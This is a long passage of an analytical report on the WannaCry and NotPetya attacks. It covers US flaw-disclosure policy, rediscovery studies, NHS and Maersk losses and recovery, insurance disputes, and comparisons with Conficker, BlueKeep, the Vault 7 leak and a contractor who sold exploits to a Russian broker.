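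The formula gives a growth rate of zero for NotPetya, because NotPetya never tried random internet addresses. N was not fixed either, since one administrator's password could give NotPetya access to patched machines. No fitted model of NotPetya appears to be public, and a useful one would probably have to track who was logged in where, which is much harder than counting unpatched machines.

### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

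If the NSA had told Microsoft about the SMB flaw when it first found it, N would have been much smaller by 2017. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell a software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" are the competing interests of different agencies. Officials weigh a flaw's value to spies, soldiers and police against the harm it could do if someone else used it.

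The White House published a charter for the VEP on 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry. According to Sauter (2017), in *Document*, it sets out how the government will tell companies about flaws or keep them secret for intelligence purposes. The charter gives the decision to a board of officials from departments such as Commerce, the Treasury and Homeland Security, and from the CIA and the NSA. They must consider how widely people use the software and how likely others are to find the flaw. If they keep a flaw secret, they must review the decision every year.

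The charter has some weak points. The NSA, which has the most to lose from disclosure, runs the board's secretariat. Agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers can prevent the government from disclosing a flaw. And the charter is a policy, so a president can change it without Congress.

Herr, Ablon and colleagues, in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, quote a disclosure rate of 91 percent. This rate offers limited reassurance because it counts all flaws equally. A government could report dozens of minor flaws, keep the one behind EternalBlue secret and still have a high rate. The figure also does not show how long the government had used a flaw before reporting it.

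### How often others find the same flaw

A secret flaw is dangerous mainly if somebody else learns of it. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often others independently find such a flaw, and their estimates differ by a factor of two to four.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied 207 zero-days from a private group whose stock they considered similar to a government's. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 2,600 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL encryption library.

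| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as rediscovery | A flaw from the private stock becomes publicly known | Two parties independently report the same flaw |
| Rate within 90 days | Under 1 percent | 9.5 percent (Chrome), 20.2 percent (Android) |
| Rate within a year | About 5.7 percent | 10.8 percent (Chrome), 21.9 percent (Android) |

Most of the gap probably arises because the two samples contained different kinds of flaw. The private group kept flaws for which it could build working exploits, and about 60 percent were in closed-source software, mainly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues used flaws reported in open-source software, where anyone can read the code and companies pay rewards for reports. When many people search the same code, often with the same tools, two of them are more likely to find the same flaw. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the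 rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

RAND's sample seems the better match for the NSA's stock, although it is small, with complete dates for only about 127 flaws, and nobody outside the project can check it. The larger dataset is public, which let its own authors find a serious mistake. Their first version had counted some duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had generated. The correction lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

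They also dropped a suggestion from the original *Taking Stock* of July 2017 that rediscovered US government flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. This figure relied on an estimate of the size of the NSA's stock, and by October they thought the public evidence could not support such a calculation.

Both studies miss rediscoveries that are kept secret, and for EternalBlue this matters more than the gap between their results. RAND counted a rediscovery only when a flaw became publicly known, and Herr and colleagues could count only people who reported what they found. Neither dataset would include a foreign spy agency that finds a flaw and quietly uses it, which is the case the VEP is supposed to guard against.

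Even at RAND's low rate of 5.7 percent a year, others have about a 25 percent chance (1 − 0.943⁵) of finding a flaw within five years. That is a large risk for a flaw in nearly every Windows computer.

### What the rediscovery rate leaves out

EternalBlue became public because somebody stole the exploit, not because someone else found the flaw. Herr and colleagues mention theft as a separate way for tools to spread and give the Shadow Brokers as their example. They note that others had already found and patched only one of five serious flaws in the leak. They warn against drawing a general rate from so few cases, but an official who looked only at the chance of rediscovery would have missed the risk that the other four would be stolen.

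If an agency held 100 secret flaws and lost the whole collection once every 20 years on average, the yearly risk of exposure for any one flaw would rise from 5.7 percent to 1 − (0.943 × 0.95), or about 10.4 percent. Over five years, the risk would rise from 25 to 42 percent. The 20-year figure is invented, because nobody has enough cases to estimate the real frequency.

The two risks also differ in ways the averages don't show. Rediscovery would expose five or six of the 100 flaws in a typical year, one at a time, and whoever found one would still need to write an exploit. A theft would expose all 100 at once, with finished exploits for many of them. Software makers would have to fix all the flaws at the same time, and their customers would have to install every fix. Each flaw added to the collection makes it more attractive to steal. The risk of theft also depends on the agency's security,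 which outside experts on software flaws can't assess.

Using a flaw also carries a risk, because the target may capture the exploit, as Symantec suspects Buckeye did. Keeping the flaw in reserve avoids this risk but produces no intelligence.

### The argument over stockpiling

Two days after WannaCry struck, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that governments should have to report flaws to software makers instead of storing, selling or exploiting them. His main reason was that exploits in government hands had repeatedly leaked and harmed ordinary people. Microsoft had an obvious interest in shifting attention away from its own faulty code, but that interest doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. The NSA benefited from keeping the flaw secret, while hospitals and shipping companies around the world unknowingly carried much of the risk.

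Rob Joyce, who had run the NSA's hacking unit and was by then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, replied in a blog post published alongside the charter. He argued that the government needs some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). He called weighing the risks and benefits a vital responsibility of the government, which implies that it should neither disclose every flaw nor keep every flaw secret.

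RAND's results give this position some support. If flaws are so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, fixing one leaves an attacker with many others, and the public gains little. If flaws are hard to find, an adversary is unlikely to have the same one. Disclosure can also reveal past operations, because a target that learns of the flaw can search old records for signs of a break-in.

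The argument that flaws are too plentiful for fixing one to matter is much stronger for an ordinary flaw than for the one behind EternalBlue. An attacker who wants to get into one particular office may have many other ways in. But very few flaws let a worm spread between machines without a password or a click, and fixing one of those protects many people even if thousands of lesser flaws remain. A sensible policy would probably set a far higher bar for keeping such flaws secret, and would assume that thieves may one day publish whatever the agency holds. The NSA warned Microsoft only after it had reason to fear that the exploit had been stolen.

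### The policy in 2026

The United States still keeps some flaws for its own use. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue that the VEP has to change because AI will soon find many more flaws. The 2017 rediscovery rates are probably too low now, because many people search the same code with similar AI models, and Herr and colleagues counted two parties finding a flaw with the same tool as a real rediscovery. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a growing tension between offensive and defensive interests and calls for governments, software makers and emergency teams to coordinate disclosure.

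Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register, told the Treasury secretary to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA and others. The clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, coordinates finding and fixing flaws, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises for it were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

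Gold Eagle does not obviously settle the old question of who decides when a software maker learns of a flaw in its product, which Schlangen (2026) raises in *When AI Finds a Software Flaw*. Because the NSA is among the agencies consulted, a company might reasonably worry that its report could help spies before it helps customers.

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use and had told the government privately. The agencies said there was no immediate, widespread threat, but did not say which encryption they meant. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that this leaves the public and security experts to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs". Administrators knew that something was wrong but not which systems to fix, whereas in March 2017 they had a patch but did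 not know how urgent it was.

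## Inquiries and studies of what victims lost

England's National Health Service (NHS) is probably the best-documented victim of WannaCry, because two official inquiries and a team of academics studied what happened to it. NotPetya's best-known victims were private companies, which described their losses to investors, journalists and eventually judges. These records show fairly clearly why patches were missing and how victims recovered, but much less clearly how much damage the attacks did in total. No one seems to have published a calculation for the usual figures of $4 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

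### Disruption in English hospitals

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, or about a third, according to the 2017 *Investigation* by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. The trusts run hospitals, ambulances, mental health care and community services. At 34 of the 80, WannaCry locked staff out of computers or medical equipment. It also infected 595 of England's roughly 7,500 family doctors' practices, or 8 percent.

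The other 46 trusts had few infected machines or none. Some had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because they had received no central advice in time. Others had disconnected from the NHS's national network, or could not open records they shared with an infected neighbouring trust. Staff went back to pen and paper. More trusts therefore lost services through precautions and broken connections than through encrypted files. The precautions may have been sensible, since a trust that left everything running might have become infected.

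Five hospitals, including the Royal London (a major trauma centre), had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. Two were still doing so the following Tuesday. Hospitals also cancelled at least 139 urgent appointments for patients who might have had cancer.

NHS England, which led the health service's response to WannaCry, counted 6,912 cancelled first appointments between 12 and 18 May. The better-known figure of about 19,000 is its estimate for first and follow-up appointments combined. It calculated 19,494 from the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments, assuming that hospitals had cancelled both at the same rate, and decided not to look for the actual total. Nobody counted the appointments that family doctors cancelled or the ambulances that hospitals turned away.

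Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, used hospitals' routine records instead. They measured how activity at infected trusts changed in the week from 12 May, compared with other weeks that spring, and subtracted the change at uninfected trusts. For example, if daily admissions fell by 10 at infected hospitals and rose by 3 at the others, they would attribute a fall of 13 to WannaCry. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all hospitals equally that week.

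In the week of the WannaCry attack, infected NHS trusts admitted 6 percent fewer patients than expected, with planned admissions down 9 percent and emergency admissions down 4 percent. They also cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected, with an uncertainty range of 9,500 to 17,600. The official estimate of 19,494 cancellations is higher, but cancellations at the 46 trusts that were disrupted but not infected could easily account for the difference, so the estimate looks reasonable despite its rough method. Activity across England was not unusually low that week.

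Hospitals in the comparison group that took in diverted patients looked busier than normal, which exaggerates the fall at infected trusts. Disrupted trusts in the same group would make the fall look smaller. Infected hospitals may also have failed to record some patients they treated while their computers were down.

Deaths in emergency departments did not rise, and no NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, but this is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. The average trust had about one emergency department death every three days, so a small increase would have been very hard to detect. A delayed cancer diagnosis would not have appeared in these figures.

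### The warnings and the missing patches

The NHS had several warnings before WannaCry. In 2014 the government told trusts to make firm plans to replace Windows XP. In July 2016, two reviews warned the Department of Health that a cyberattack could cut doctors off from patient records, but the department did not publish its formal response until two months after WannaCry. Ransomware forced the Northern Lincolnshire and Goole trust to cancel 2,800 appointments in October 2016, and WannaCry infected the same trust seven months later.

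NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, also alerted trusts to this particular flaw and Microsoft's patch for it in March and April 2017. The National Audit Office dates the alerts to 17 March and 28 April. *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018) gives 16 March and 25 April, and adds that the April alert followed a tip from BT, which ran the NHS network, about a specific threat. On either set of dates, the first alert came within three days of the patch and the second at least two weeks before the attack.

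NHS Digital could advise trusts to install a patch but could not order them to, and the department had no formal way to check whether they had followed the advice. By 12 May, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts that agreed to a visit, and none had passed.

William Smart, the chief information officer for health and social care, asked local organisations what had gone wrong. More than half said they had put off patches because they worried that the downtime would affect patients. This was a real difficulty, because restarting the computers in a busy ward causes a small, immediate disruption to prevent an attack that may never come. Smart recommended that every trust give a board-level director the authority to insist on regular maintenance.

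About 5 percent of NHS computers and devices still ran Windows XP, some of them inside MRI scanners that only the supplier could update. Trusts could have separated these machines from the rest of the network, though this would have meant more manual work. But most infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March.

Larger trusts also seem to have been more likely to be infected. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 had more staff than the median trust. Some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain. A large network also has more machines through which a worm can enter and spread. The auditors found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's management, but the inspectors who rated management did not yet assess cybersecurity.

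### A trust that had installed the patch

*Protecting our digital medicine infrastructure* (Adams, Connor and Whittaker, 2019) describes the attack at Southport and Ormskirk, one of the 34 infected trusts, where Adams worked. The trust had installed Microsoft's patch on more than 1,500 desktop computers in the weeks before the attack, so Smart's statement that none of the 80 affected organisations had applied it can't be quite right. The National Audit Office said, more carefully, that all the infected organisations had unpatched or unsupported systems, which is true of a trust that missed even a few machines.

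Staff at Southport and Ormskirk first reported strange messages on their screens at about 11:30 on the Friday morning. The trust shut down every system within 45 minutes, and WannaCry infected only 0.6 percent of its hardware. This low rate is some of the best evidence from any victim that patching limited the infection, though the quick shutdown presumably helped.

The patch did a lot to prevent infection at the trust, but much less to prevent disruption. Managers had good reason to switch everything off, because they could not have known on Friday morning how far the worm would spread. Even the catering and finance systems went down. Staff relied on telephones, radio handsets and paper, and gradually restoring the systems took seven days.

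### Trusts that escaped

An inquiry that starts with victims will nearly always find mistakes, because nearly every organisation makes some. To judge how much the patch helped the NHS, we would need to know how many of the other 156 trusts had installed it before 12 May, and neither inquiry gives that number. The auditors visited one trust, the Royal Marsden, that is not on their list of infected or disrupted trusts, but one trust is too few for a comparison.

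All 88 inspected trusts failed, but WannaCry locked only 34 trusts out of their devices, so at least 54 trusts failed the inspection and were not locked out. If investigators had looked only at the victims, a failed inspection would have seemed to explain the infections.

Chance accounts for some of the difference. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two of England's regions. NHS England believes the worm arrived there earlier in the day, before the kill switch was active, and does not think security was worse there. Investigators later found 21 more trusts where machines had contacted the kill-switch domain, though some of these contacts may have come from security staff running checks. If all 21 trusts were infected, the kill switch prevented the number of locked-out trusts from rising from 34 to 55.

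The day of the week also helped, because most doctors' practices close at weekends and technicians had two days to work on the practices' computers. By Sunday evening, 44 percent of practices had the necessary patches, though some may have had them before the attack. The opening statement at a House of Commons hearing on the two inquiries included the remark that "we were fortunate that the attack was not more damaging".

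### What WannaCry cost the NHS

Ghafur and colleagues valued the lost activity at infected trusts at £5.9 million, with a margin of error from £3.6 million to £8.2 million. They multiplied the number of missing admissions and appointments by the average price the NHS pays for each. They calculated that the loss would have been about £35 million if WannaCry had infected every trust equally badly. Neither figure includes family doctors or the cost of repairing computers.

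The official estimate is much higher, at £92 million. It comes from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018), which admits that nobody had systematically collected data on costs. The estimate has three parts:

- £19 million for lost patient care. The department assumed that the attack disrupted 1 percent of NHS care for one week. Smart puts day-to-day NHS spending at around £110 billion a year, and 1 percent of a week's share of that is about £21 million, so this part is little more than the assumption expressed in pounds.
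- £0.5 million for IT support during the attack. The department assumed that each of the 80 trusts needed one extra specialist for five days.
- £72 million for IT work in the following weeks. The department based this on the size of each organisation and how badly the attack had disrupted it, with only a few anecdotal reports of actual costs.

Almost 80 percent of the total therefore depends on the part with the least evidence. The total could still be about right. Barts Health, the trust that runs the Royal London, estimated its own costs at £4.8 million, including lost income and outside experts. If all 34 infected trusts had lost that much, their combined losses would be £163 million, but Barts is one of the largest trusts in England.

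After the attack, the government spent £61 million on local NHS computer security in the 2017–18 financial year and planned to spend more than £250 million nationally by 2021. The share of NHS devices running Windows XP fell to 1.8 percent by January 2018. *Ransomware*, a later study of attacks on Windows login systems, mentions that about 2,300 NHS computers still ran XP in 2019.

### How Maersk rebuilt its network

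NotPetya destroyed most of the office network of Maersk, a Danish company that carries close to a fifth of the world's containers. In August 2017 the company expected to lose $200 million to $300 million, Security Affairs reported. In Maersk's *Annual Magazine 2017/18*, chief executive Søren Skou put the effect on profits at $250 million to $300 million. The company's underlying profit for the whole year was $356 million.

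Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, described the recovery at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* quotes him as saying that staff reinstalled 45,000 PCs, 4,000 servers and 2,500 applications in ten days. He said the work would normally take six months, according to Ti Insight, a logistics research firm. Shipping volume fell by only 20 percent during the recovery because employees handled the rest by hand.

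The recovery may have taken slightly longer than ten days. Deloitte, which helped with it, says in its *UK Impact Report* that a team checked the security of all new servers and processed more than 1,200 in ten days. If both accounts cover the same ten days, most of the 4,000 servers must have come later or skipped the check. Both organisations also had an interest in making the recovery sound impressive. Still, rebuilding even 1,200 servers in ten days was remarkably fast.

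Snabe credited "human resilience", but Maersk was also extremely lucky. The journalist Andy Greenberg, who interviewed employees for a 2018 article in Wired, reported that technicians had found backups of most individual servers, between three and seven days old. They could not find a backup of the domain controllers, the servers that hold the directory of a company's users and computers and control who may log in to what. Without that directory, the restored servers could not have identified users.

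Maersk had about 150 domain controllers around the world, and each one copied its data to the others. Any of them could therefore replace one that broke down, but this gave little protection against malware that wiped them all at once. One controller, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had disconnected it before NotPetya arrived. The internet connection there was too slow to send its data to the recovery team in England, and none of the Ghanaian staff had a British visa, so one of them flew to Nigeria and handed a hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London.

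A power cut had thus preserved a copy of Maersk's directory, as an offline backup would have. Maersk would probably have recovered without that copy, but technicians would have had to recreate tens of thousands of accounts and permissions, which could have taken far longer. Keeping an offline backup would have cost almost nothing compared with the loss.

Maersk also had advantages that had little to do with cybersecurity. It could afford thousands of new computers and hundreds of outside experts. Greenberg reported that NotPetya had not infected the computers on Maersk's ships, so they could keep sailing while port staff worked out what was on board. A small Ukrainian company with the same infection might have lacked backups, consultants and the money to replace its machines. Nobody seems to have studied how such companies recovered.

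### Merck and other companies

The American drug maker Merck recovered more slowly. A month after the attack, it told investors that it had largely restored packaging but was not yet making the bulk ingredients for its medicines. It later borrowed doses of Gardasil, its vaccine against a virus that causes cervical cancer, from a US government stockpile. The stockpile existed for shortages of any kind, and it protected patients during this one.

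Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, collected the losses that eight listed companies reported:

| Company | Reported cost | Cost as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | 0.7% |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | 1.2% |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | 0.4% |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | 0.3% |
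| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | 0.5% |
| Nuance (speech software) | $92 million | 1.6% |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | 0.6% |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | 0.04% |

The total is about $1.8 billion. The companies did not all count the same things, and some of the sales counted as lost may only have moved to the next quarter. Beiersdorf, for example, said the attack had delayed €35 million of sales.

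WPP lost unusually little for its size. Crosignani and colleagues say that its systems were not fully integrated, which limited the damage. WPP had grown by buying other agencies, so this was probably a result of those acquisitions and not a security measure. It is a useful real-world example of network separation limiting the damage from NotPetya, but an advertising agency may also lose less than a factory when its computers stop.

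The list has the same weakness as the NHS inquiries. Companies generally tell investors about an attack only if it does serious damage, so a company with an office in Ukraine and a well-separated network would have had nothing to report and would not be on the list. The number of such companies is unknown.

### Losses passed on to customers

When Maersk could not move containers and Merck could not fill orders, their customers suffered too. To measure these losses, Crosignani and colleagues identified the customers from a commercial database of almost a million business relationships. They then compared how the customers' profits changed after the attack with the change at similar firms that did not deal with any of the eight companies. Ghafur and colleagues used the same basic method for hospitals.

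Customers' profitability fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to similar firms, according to the economists' own summary, *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021). They estimate that customers lost $7.3 billion in total, about four times what the eight companies reported losing, and call this figure conservative. They found no significant losses among the eight companies' suppliers or among the affected customers' own customers.

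Customers lost the most when they had few other suppliers in the same industry or bought specialised products. A factory that uses three shipping lines can move its orders from Maersk to the other two, but a firm that needs a specially designed component has to wait because it is hard to replace at short notice.

Many customers got through the disruption by using their cash reserves and borrowing from banks. Using confidential records of loans by large American banks, the economists found that affected customers drew more heavily on credit lines, which are loans a bank has agreed in advance to provide when needed. The banks judged these customers riskier and charged them higher interest, but the customers did not have to cut jobs or investment. The economists point out that NotPetya did not hit the banks in their study, and that the outcome could have been much worse if it had.

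Affected customers were more likely than similar firms to find new suppliers in the same industry, and over time they were more likely to stop buying from the company that NotPetya had hit. This was another way for customers to protect themselves against the next attack on a supplier. It also meant that companies like Maersk lost business, which may not have been included in the losses they announced.

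The main doubt about the $7.3 billion estimate is whether the comparison firms were similar enough. The estimate depends entirely on eight attacked companies, two of them in transport. If something else hurt firms with a lot of international shipping in the second half of 2017, the method could attribute that harm to NotPetya. This is less likely because customers with fewer alternatives lost more, a pattern that a general problem in world trade would not necessarily produce.

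The figure is also not a net loss to the world economy. If a shop ran out of one manufacturer's goods and people bought a competitor's, the competitor's gain offset part of the loss. But the study leaves out companies in Ukraine and Russia, government agencies and hospitals, whose losses would add to the total.

### Where the global totals come from

The $4 billion figure for WannaCry comes from Cyence, a company that modelled cyber risks for insurers. CBS News reported it on 16 May 2017, four days after the outbreak began, as an estimate of what the attack might eventually cost. The same article mentioned other forecasts in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody could have added up the losses by then, because many victims were still working out which computers they had lost.

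In July, Reuters again quoted Cyence, which now put the cost of WannaCry at $8 billion, double its estimate from two months earlier, and the cost of NotPetya at $850 million. Eight companies alone later reported more than twice that amount in losses from NotPetya. Cyence's models may have been useful for comparing insurance risks, but these figures are very poor evidence of what either attack cost.

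A rough calculation gives little support to the higher figures. If WannaCry damaged 300,000 computers, a $4 billion loss would average about $13,000 per computer. That is possible for a computer that controls a production line, but it seems high for an average that includes home computers and machines whose owners only had to reinstall Windows.

The $10 billion damage estimate for NotPetya comes from the White House. Greenberg reported it in 2018 as a government assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, had confirmed to him. The government does not appear to have published how it calculated the figure. Later works, including the New York Fed economists' summary, repeat the number without explaining it, so they do not independently confirm it.

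The evidence supports a total cost for NotPetya of at least about $2 billion, allowing for Ukraine and for companies outside the table. The White House figure of $10 billion is plausible but unproven. The eight companies' losses of $1.8 billion and their customers' losses of $7.3 billion add up to nearly that much, but the sum doesn't confirm the White House figure. The economists published their estimate two years after that figure became known, and there is no sign that officials had counted customers' losses.

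### Who paid

Merck had $1.75 billion in property insurance that covered damage to its computers and data. It claimed about $1.4 billion, roughly twice the cost it had reported for 2017. The claim and the reported cost cover different periods and kinds of loss, and a company has an incentive to estimate its losses high when it makes an insurance claim.

Many of the insurers refused to pay. Their policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and they could argue that NotPetya qualified because the United States and Britain had publicly blamed the Russian military for it.

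Merck sued its insurers in New Jersey and won in December 2021. An appeals court upheld the decision in May 2023. It held that the war exclusion required some kind of military action and did not apply to an attack on ordinary businesses through an accounting program, whoever was behind it. Merck and the remaining insurers settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

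Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits, had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, which it sued in Illinois in 2018 for more than $100 million. They settled in 2022, also on secret terms, so this case produced no ruling on what counts as war.

It is impossible to say exactly how the losses were divided. Insurers eventually bore part of the cost, but Merck and Mondelez first had to pay for their own recovery and wait years for a settlement, which small companies often can't survive. The customers who lost $7.3 billion could not normally claim on their supplier's property policy, and most probably had no insurance against this kind of loss.

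Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its members to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from their standard cyber policies starting in March 2023. Victims of another attack like NotPetya might therefore bear more of the loss than Merck did.

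## Comparisons with other leaks and other worms

WannaCry and NotPetya came from the same leak, so other cases are needed to judge whether the patch, the kill switch or the attackers' choices mattered most. Conficker, a worm from 2008, infected far more computers than WannaCry even though Microsoft had already issued a patch. BlueKeep, a Windows flaw from 2019, looked as dangerous as the one EternalBlue exploited, but no large worm followed. A large set of the CIA's hacking files leaked a few weeks before EternalBlue became public, but no attack like WannaCry resulted. More recently, criminals have obtained iPhone exploits of a quality once limited to governments and their suppliers.

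### Conficker spread despite the patch

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an emergency patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers. As with EternalBlue, an attacker could take over many machines by sending them messages over the network, without a password or any action by the user. The Conficker worm, which used this flaw, appeared about four weeks later. Estimates of its size in early 2009 range from a few million computers to about 15 million, with the same counting problems as the WannaCry figures.

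WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install the patch, about twice as long as Conficker's first victims had. But Conficker infected most of its victims in January 2009 or later, after they too had had at least 59 days to patch, so the difference explains little. Having a patch available for two months was not enough to prevent a huge outbreak.

A version of Conficker from late December 2008 also spread by copying itself onto USB drives and guessing weak passwords, so, like NotPetya, it could infect patched machines.

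Conficker is most comparable to WannaCry in its use of web domains. Every day, it generated a list of 250 domains and checked them for new instructions. Microsoft and a group of security companies and domain registries began registering these domains in advance, much as Marcus Hutchins later registered WannaCry's. This let them count infected machines and made it harder for the attackers to send orders, but it didn't stop the worm from spreading, because Conficker, unlike WannaCry, wasn't programmed to shut down when a domain answered. The attackers then released a version that generated 50,000 domains a day.

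The defenders of 2009 were better organised than Hutchins and worked for much longer, but he achieved more in an afternoon because of differences in the attackers' code. This is probably the strongest evidence from any other case that luck helped to limit WannaCry.

The number of machines a worm infects is a poor guide to the damage it does, though. Conficker infected millions, but its operators did little with them beyond installing some spam software and fake antivirus programs in April 2009. If they had encrypted the machines' files instead, the losses could have been far greater than WannaCry's.

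### Why BlueKeep led to no large worm

BlueKeep was a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported it to Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 May 2019 and warned that a worm could exploit the flaw as WannaCry had exploited an earlier one. This time Microsoft gave Windows XP owners a free patch on the first day. On 4 June the NSA publicly urged everyone to install the update. Mike McNerney had complained that this kind of warning was missing in 2017.

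Measurements of patching are only weak evidence that the warnings were responsible for what followed. BitSight's scans found about 970,000 vulnerable machines on the open internet at the end of May and still about 800,000 in early July, after seven weeks of official warnings. That was more than enough for a worm, and more than three times the roughly 240,000 machines that researchers had found open to EternalBlue just after WannaCry.

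The difficulty of writing an exploit is a better explanation for the lack of a BlueKeep worm. The Shadow Brokers had published a finished tool that the NSA had spent years improving. Attackers had to write their own exploit for BlueKeep, and a mistake usually crashed the target. A public version appeared in Metasploit only on 6 September, 115 days after the patch. Its user had to select the target's type of system by hand, which a worm would have needed to do automatically.

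The first known mass attack came in late October. The researcher Kevin Beaumont noticed that his decoy machines were crashing, and Hutchins found traces of a BlueKeep exploit in the crash data. The attackers were trying to install cryptocurrency-mining software, and they worked from a list of targets instead of using a worm. An exploit that often crashes its target works poorly in a worm because a crashed machine can't pass the infection on, as Kryptos Logic's laboratory tests on Windows XP had shown.

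A BlueKeep worm would also have spread less easily inside offices, because Remote Desktop is off by default on ordinary desktops, while file sharing runs on most Windows computers. Windows 10, which the flaw did not affect, had also become much more common by 2019. A scan of the open internet doesn't measure either limit, so comparing 800,000 machines with 240,000 somewhat exaggerates the danger from BlueKeep.

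Attackers may not have wanted a worm. By 2019 many ransomware gangs chose their victims individually and demanded large sums, and a worm would have drawn attention without bringing in much more money. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can observe a decision not to attack. It also explains little about governments, which had other motives in 2017.

The difficulty of writing a reliable BlueKeep exploit probably mattered most. The warnings and the patch may also have helped, because each month without such an exploit gave owners more time to update. If the Shadow Brokers had published a finished one in June 2019, owners would have had much less time to act on the NSA's advice.

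### The CIA's Vault 7 files

WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA files it called Vault 7 on 7 March 2017, 38 days before the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue. The first batch had 7,818 web pages and 943 attachments. A CIA audit found that the leak had compromised 91 of the more than 500 malware tools the agency was using in 2016. None of the 91 is known to have led to an attack the size of WannaCry.

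Many of the tools spied on a single, carefully chosen target. One turned a smart television into a listening device, but an agent had to plug in a USB stick first. Another reached isolated networks through infected USB drives. A tool called Pandemic came somewhat closer to a worm. It ran on a computer with shared folders and replaced files as colleagues copied them, and a machine that received such a file might then have infected others in the same way. But it depended on people copying and opening files, which made it much slower than EternalBlue.

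WikiLeaks also removed some details before releasing the material and at first held back most of the source code, so readers got manuals and descriptions, whereas the Shadow Brokers had released working programs. WikiLeaks offered software makers technical details before publishing them, but by its own account only Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had received information on flaws by 19 March. Early warnings from WikiLeaks therefore can't explain much of the difference.

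One flaw described in the files helps separate the effect of what was leaked from the effect of how it was released. Cisco studied the documents and found that attackers could remotely take control of more than 300 models of its network switches if an old remote-login feature was on. It announced this on 17 March but had no patch until May. In the meantime, an outside researcher worked out the attack and published an exploit. A skilled person could therefore rebuild a dangerous tool from a description, though it took weeks, and even then no mass attack followed. There are far fewer switches than Windows computers, and many owners could turn off the feature.

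WikiLeaks initially held back the CIA's code, which may have delayed misuse more than prevented it. In November 2017 it published the source code of Hive, the CIA's system for controlling its implants. About five years later, Chinese researchers found attackers using a modified version.

The authorities did find the source of this leak. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, in July 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in February 2024. His case shows that the failure to identify the Shadow Brokers' source was not inevitable, but his conviction could not contain the files, which had already been public for more than five years.

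### The executive who sold exploits to a Russian broker

Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. He stole at least eight exploit components between April 2022 and August 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His contracts with the broker were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million. A judge sentenced him in February 2026.

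Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. Williams copied the files to a portable hard drive and moved them to his own computer, where he removed anything that identified him or the company. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the company learned of a leak in October 2024, when part of one of its products turned up with a foreign broker. It put Williams in charge of the employee who was investigating. The only breach of the network that the inquiry found was by a former employee who had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. In June 2025, days before meeting the FBI, Williams sold another exploit for $500,000.

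An air gap protects against outsiders, but Williams had permission to be on the network. After Edward Snowden's leak, the NSA planned to require two people for any copying to removable media. A similar rule might have stopped Williams, though as a general manager he could perhaps have evaded it.

The US Treasury identified the buyer as Operation Zero and imposed sanctions on it and its owner. Officials say Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold, but he kept selling.

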